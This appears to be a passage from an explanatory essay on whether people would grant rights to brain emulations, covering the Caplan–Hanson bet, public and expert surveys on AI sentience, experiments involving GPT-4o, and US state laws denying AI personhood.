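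A fetus and a man in a vegetative state score about 0.5, so Caplan would still win the bet if an emulation scored slightly higher than both. But a score of 0.55 would hardly fit his prediction that people would treat emulations like characters in a video game. Later work also gives a reason to be wary of betting on a single score. *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (Weisman, Dweck and Markman, 2017) reports four studies that found three groups of capacities instead of two, relating to the body, the heart and the mind. The Experience score mixes hunger with embarrassment, but people might reasonably doubt that an emulation gets hungry and still believe that it can be embarrassed.

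Caplan preferred to bet on what governments would do. He bet that no country with more than 10 million people would give any AI the right to quit its job unilaterally, and that the United States would not extend the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, to AIs. He would have been happy to let the bets run for a century. Since neither man could expect to collect after that long, he proposed that Hanson pay him immediately, and that he pay Hanson if either event happened while both were alive. He would adjust the odds for the shorter period.

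These bets avoid the problem of cheap talk, but they are a poor test of sympathy for emulations. Caplan would win if nobody ever built one, and he thinks it extremely unlikely that anybody will.

### What people have told surveys since

The Sentience Institute, an American research group, has asked larger samples about artificial minds in its AIMS surveys. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports one wave from 2021 and two from 2023, with 3,500 American respondents in all. In 2023, 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel, and 69 per cent supported a ban on creating it. In 2021, 82 per cent agreed that sentient AIs should be protected from people who would intentionally inflict pain on them. Respondents that year also showed more moral concern for exact digital copies of human brains than for some other kinds of AI.

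Most of these questions describe the AI as sentient, which Caplan expects people to deny. The 82 per cent might protect an emulation from torture if they believed it could feel pain, but they did not say that they would believe this.

The accountant's copy could have trouble convincing people that it is conscious. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* describes five experiments in which a total of 3,455 people imagined future AI systems indistinguishable from humans in behaviour, appearance and function. On average, they judged even the most advanced systems about as conscious as an ant and far less conscious than a chimpanzee. Ratings were higher when the system was an exact digital copy of a human brain, when it had a physical body, when experts said it was conscious or when the participant felt emotionally connected to it. Ratings rose most when the AI had gradually changed from a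 human into a machine and kept its memories.

People might accept the accountant more readily after gradual replacement than after a destructive scan, even if the resulting program were the same. An owner could also keep a copy from winning sympathy by denying it a robot body and contact with anyone outside the firm.

In an online experiment, researchers asked 400 Americans about copies more directly. They told participants that "digital humans", exact simulations of human bodies and brains, would have the same capacity to suffer as biological humans. Participants rated various things from 0 to 100, with a typical human at 100. They then spent four rounds discussing either digital humans or chimpanzees with the language model GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them that harming such beings was as bad as harming a human.

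| Average rating | Before the conversation | After the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Digital humans' capacity to suffer | 54 | 64 |
| Badness of harming a digital human | 44 | 57 |
| Chimpanzees' capacity to suffer | 87 | 90 |
| Badness of harming a chimpanzee | 84 | 88 |

The first column supports part of Caplan's prediction. People cared about digital humans about half as much as about chimpanzees, apparently because many did not accept what the researchers had told them about suffering. But a rating of 44 is far higher than anyone would give a character in a video game. The second column partly supports Hanson, since a short conversation noticeably changed people's views, although the researchers warn that some participants may have changed their answers to please them. GPT-4o was also arguing on behalf of hypothetical beings, whereas an emulation could plead for itself and describe the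 children it missed.

Some people would not accept an emulation's claim to be conscious. In *A Philosophical Bet*, Caplan argues that the right lesson from neurology would be that thoughts require a biological brain. To him, inferring that a program simulating a brain is conscious makes no more sense than inferring that the program could be poured over a fire to put it out. Someone with this view could regard even the copy's most moving speech as only a program's output. In the experiments on future AI, participants also disagreed widely about the most advanced systems. Many gave very low ratings and others very high ones, so few actual voters may hold a view close to the average.

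Experts would probably support emulations more than the public would. In PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*, the social scientist Lucius Caviola says that only about 23 per cent of ordinary people think AI could be conscious even in principle. He and Brad Saad surveyed 67 experts, whose median estimate was a 90 per cent chance that it is possible for a computer system to have subjective experience and at least a typical human's capacity for welfare. The experts thought brain simulations more likely to be conscious than machine-learning systems. Caviola acknowledges that people may study digital minds because they already think them likely, but a separate survey of AI researchers, recruited through their conference papers, found similar results.

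Other researchers have asked what people think of mind uploading itself. Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues ran four studies with 952 participants for *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* People who valued purity and were more easily disgusted by sexual matters condemned uploading more strongly. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* reports a survey of 1,007 people, in which approval was least likely among those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt strongly that their existence mattered. Earlier research had found more approval among people who feared death.

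Disgust and religious belief may be harder to change through conversation than doubts about whether a program can feel. However, these studies measured approval of making a copy, not willingness to protect one. Someone could think it wrong both to copy the accountant and to hurt the copy, as many people do about cloning.

### What people do when harming a machine pays

Caplan's comparison with vegetarianism suggests that people would treat emulations worse than they say they would. Another reader of his post, using the name entirelyuseless, expected the opposite. The reader predicted that many people would call emulations mere computer programs, but that a little contact with one that truly acted like a human would lead them to treat it as human.

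*Moral Concern for AI* describes an experiment that bears on both predictions. In each of three rounds, 498 Americans could harm GPT-4o for a bonus, after which it vividly simulated suffering, or forgo the money and receive its thanks. Most doubted that an AI can suffer, yet on average they harmed it in 1.4 of the three rounds, and they became less willing to do so in later rounds. They behaved more kindly than their stated beliefs would suggest. But the bonus was small, and enslaving one of the first emulations could be worth far more to its owner.

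Results from games played for money are less encouraging. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people played against either another person or an AI, in games where each side could cooperate or take advantage of the other. People cooperated less with the AI and exploited its cooperation.

The two results are compatible if people dislike causing visible pain but don't mind keeping a machine's share. If people treated emulations the same way, sympathy might protect the accountant's copy from torture but do little to get it paid. Most owners would gain more from unpaid work than from cruelty, especially if Hanson is right that threats of pain are useless in complicated jobs.

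Participants in the harm experiment also had to press the button themselves and read the reply, whereas a customer who sends her tax return to a firm would never hear from the copy that prepared it. When he marked Hanson's test, Caplan partly attributed the better treatment of household slaves to the greater sympathy people feel for those they see every day. Overseers saw field slaves every day too, but owners had chosen them for their lack of sympathy. An emulation's owner could choose managers in the same way. Caplan's comparison with vegetarianism may therefore fit better than he intended, since many people who eat meat would find it hard to kill the animal.

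### Laws that already deny personhood

Several American states have passed measures against recognising AI as a legal person, although no one has yet built an artificial mind with a serious claim to rights. According to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood*, these states include Idaho, Utah and North Dakota, and legislators in Oklahoma and Ohio have introduced bills. The Oklahoma sponsor, Cody Maynard, said that AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would".

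The wording quoted from these measures does not mention emulations, so courts would have to decide whether it covers them. Utah Legislature's *H.B. 249* (2024), as first introduced, provides that a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" artificial intelligence, inanimate objects, bodies of water or land. BillTrack50 (2024) adds plants, weather and non-human animals to the list, and gives 1 May 2024 as the date the law took effect. A lawyer for the accountant's copy could argue that its intelligence is not artificial, because a firm copied it from a woman who grew up and went to school. The state could answer that the copy is a computer program and, if not artificial intelligence, an inanimate object. The state's reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of the words.

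Idaho's 2022 law reserves legal rights and personhood for human beings, according to Fox News. After a destructive scan, the copy could claim to be the same human being who walked into the laboratory. A judge who accepted a psychological theory of identity might take this seriously, but the words "human being" more naturally describe a living body. The California Law Review's *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that Idaho has also considered a bill giving embryos full personhood from conception. A state with both laws would be basing personhood on biology, since an embryo cannot think or plan and the copy can do both. Hubbard's proposed test, based on a sense of self and a plan for life, would give almost the opposite result.

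Ohio's bill would cover an emulation most clearly. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI to include "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions". This definition would cover an emulation even if the copy's lawyer pointed out that engineers distinguish emulation from simulation, because an emulation does everything a simulation does. The bill had reached a House committee by April 2026, and Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* did not then show that the committee had reported it.

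The Ohio bill would also declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes under state law. Utah bans legal personhood for AI, but animals are not legal persons either and cruelty laws protect them, so Utah could pass a similar law for emulations. If the Ohio bill passed, anyone proposing such a law there would first have to deal with its declaration that AI systems are not sentient.

According to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), the bill would prevent AI systems from marrying, owning property or holding a leading position in a business. The last restriction would make it harder for a copy to get around the property ban by running a company that owned things for it. AI systems also could not be held liable, so if the accountant's copy embezzled money, the courts would have to look for a human to hold responsible.

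State laws like these would limit what people sympathetic to a copy could do for it. A judge in Utah who became convinced that the copy was a person could not rule that it was one under state law. The copy's supporters could try to persuade the legislature to repeal the ban, or they could turn to the federal Constitution, which overrides state law. The Thirteenth Amendment prohibits slavery and involuntary servitude within the United States without specifying whom it protects, so a federal court could apply it to a copy without a change to the text. The court would first have to decide that a computer program can be a slave, and Caplan has offered to bet that no court will.
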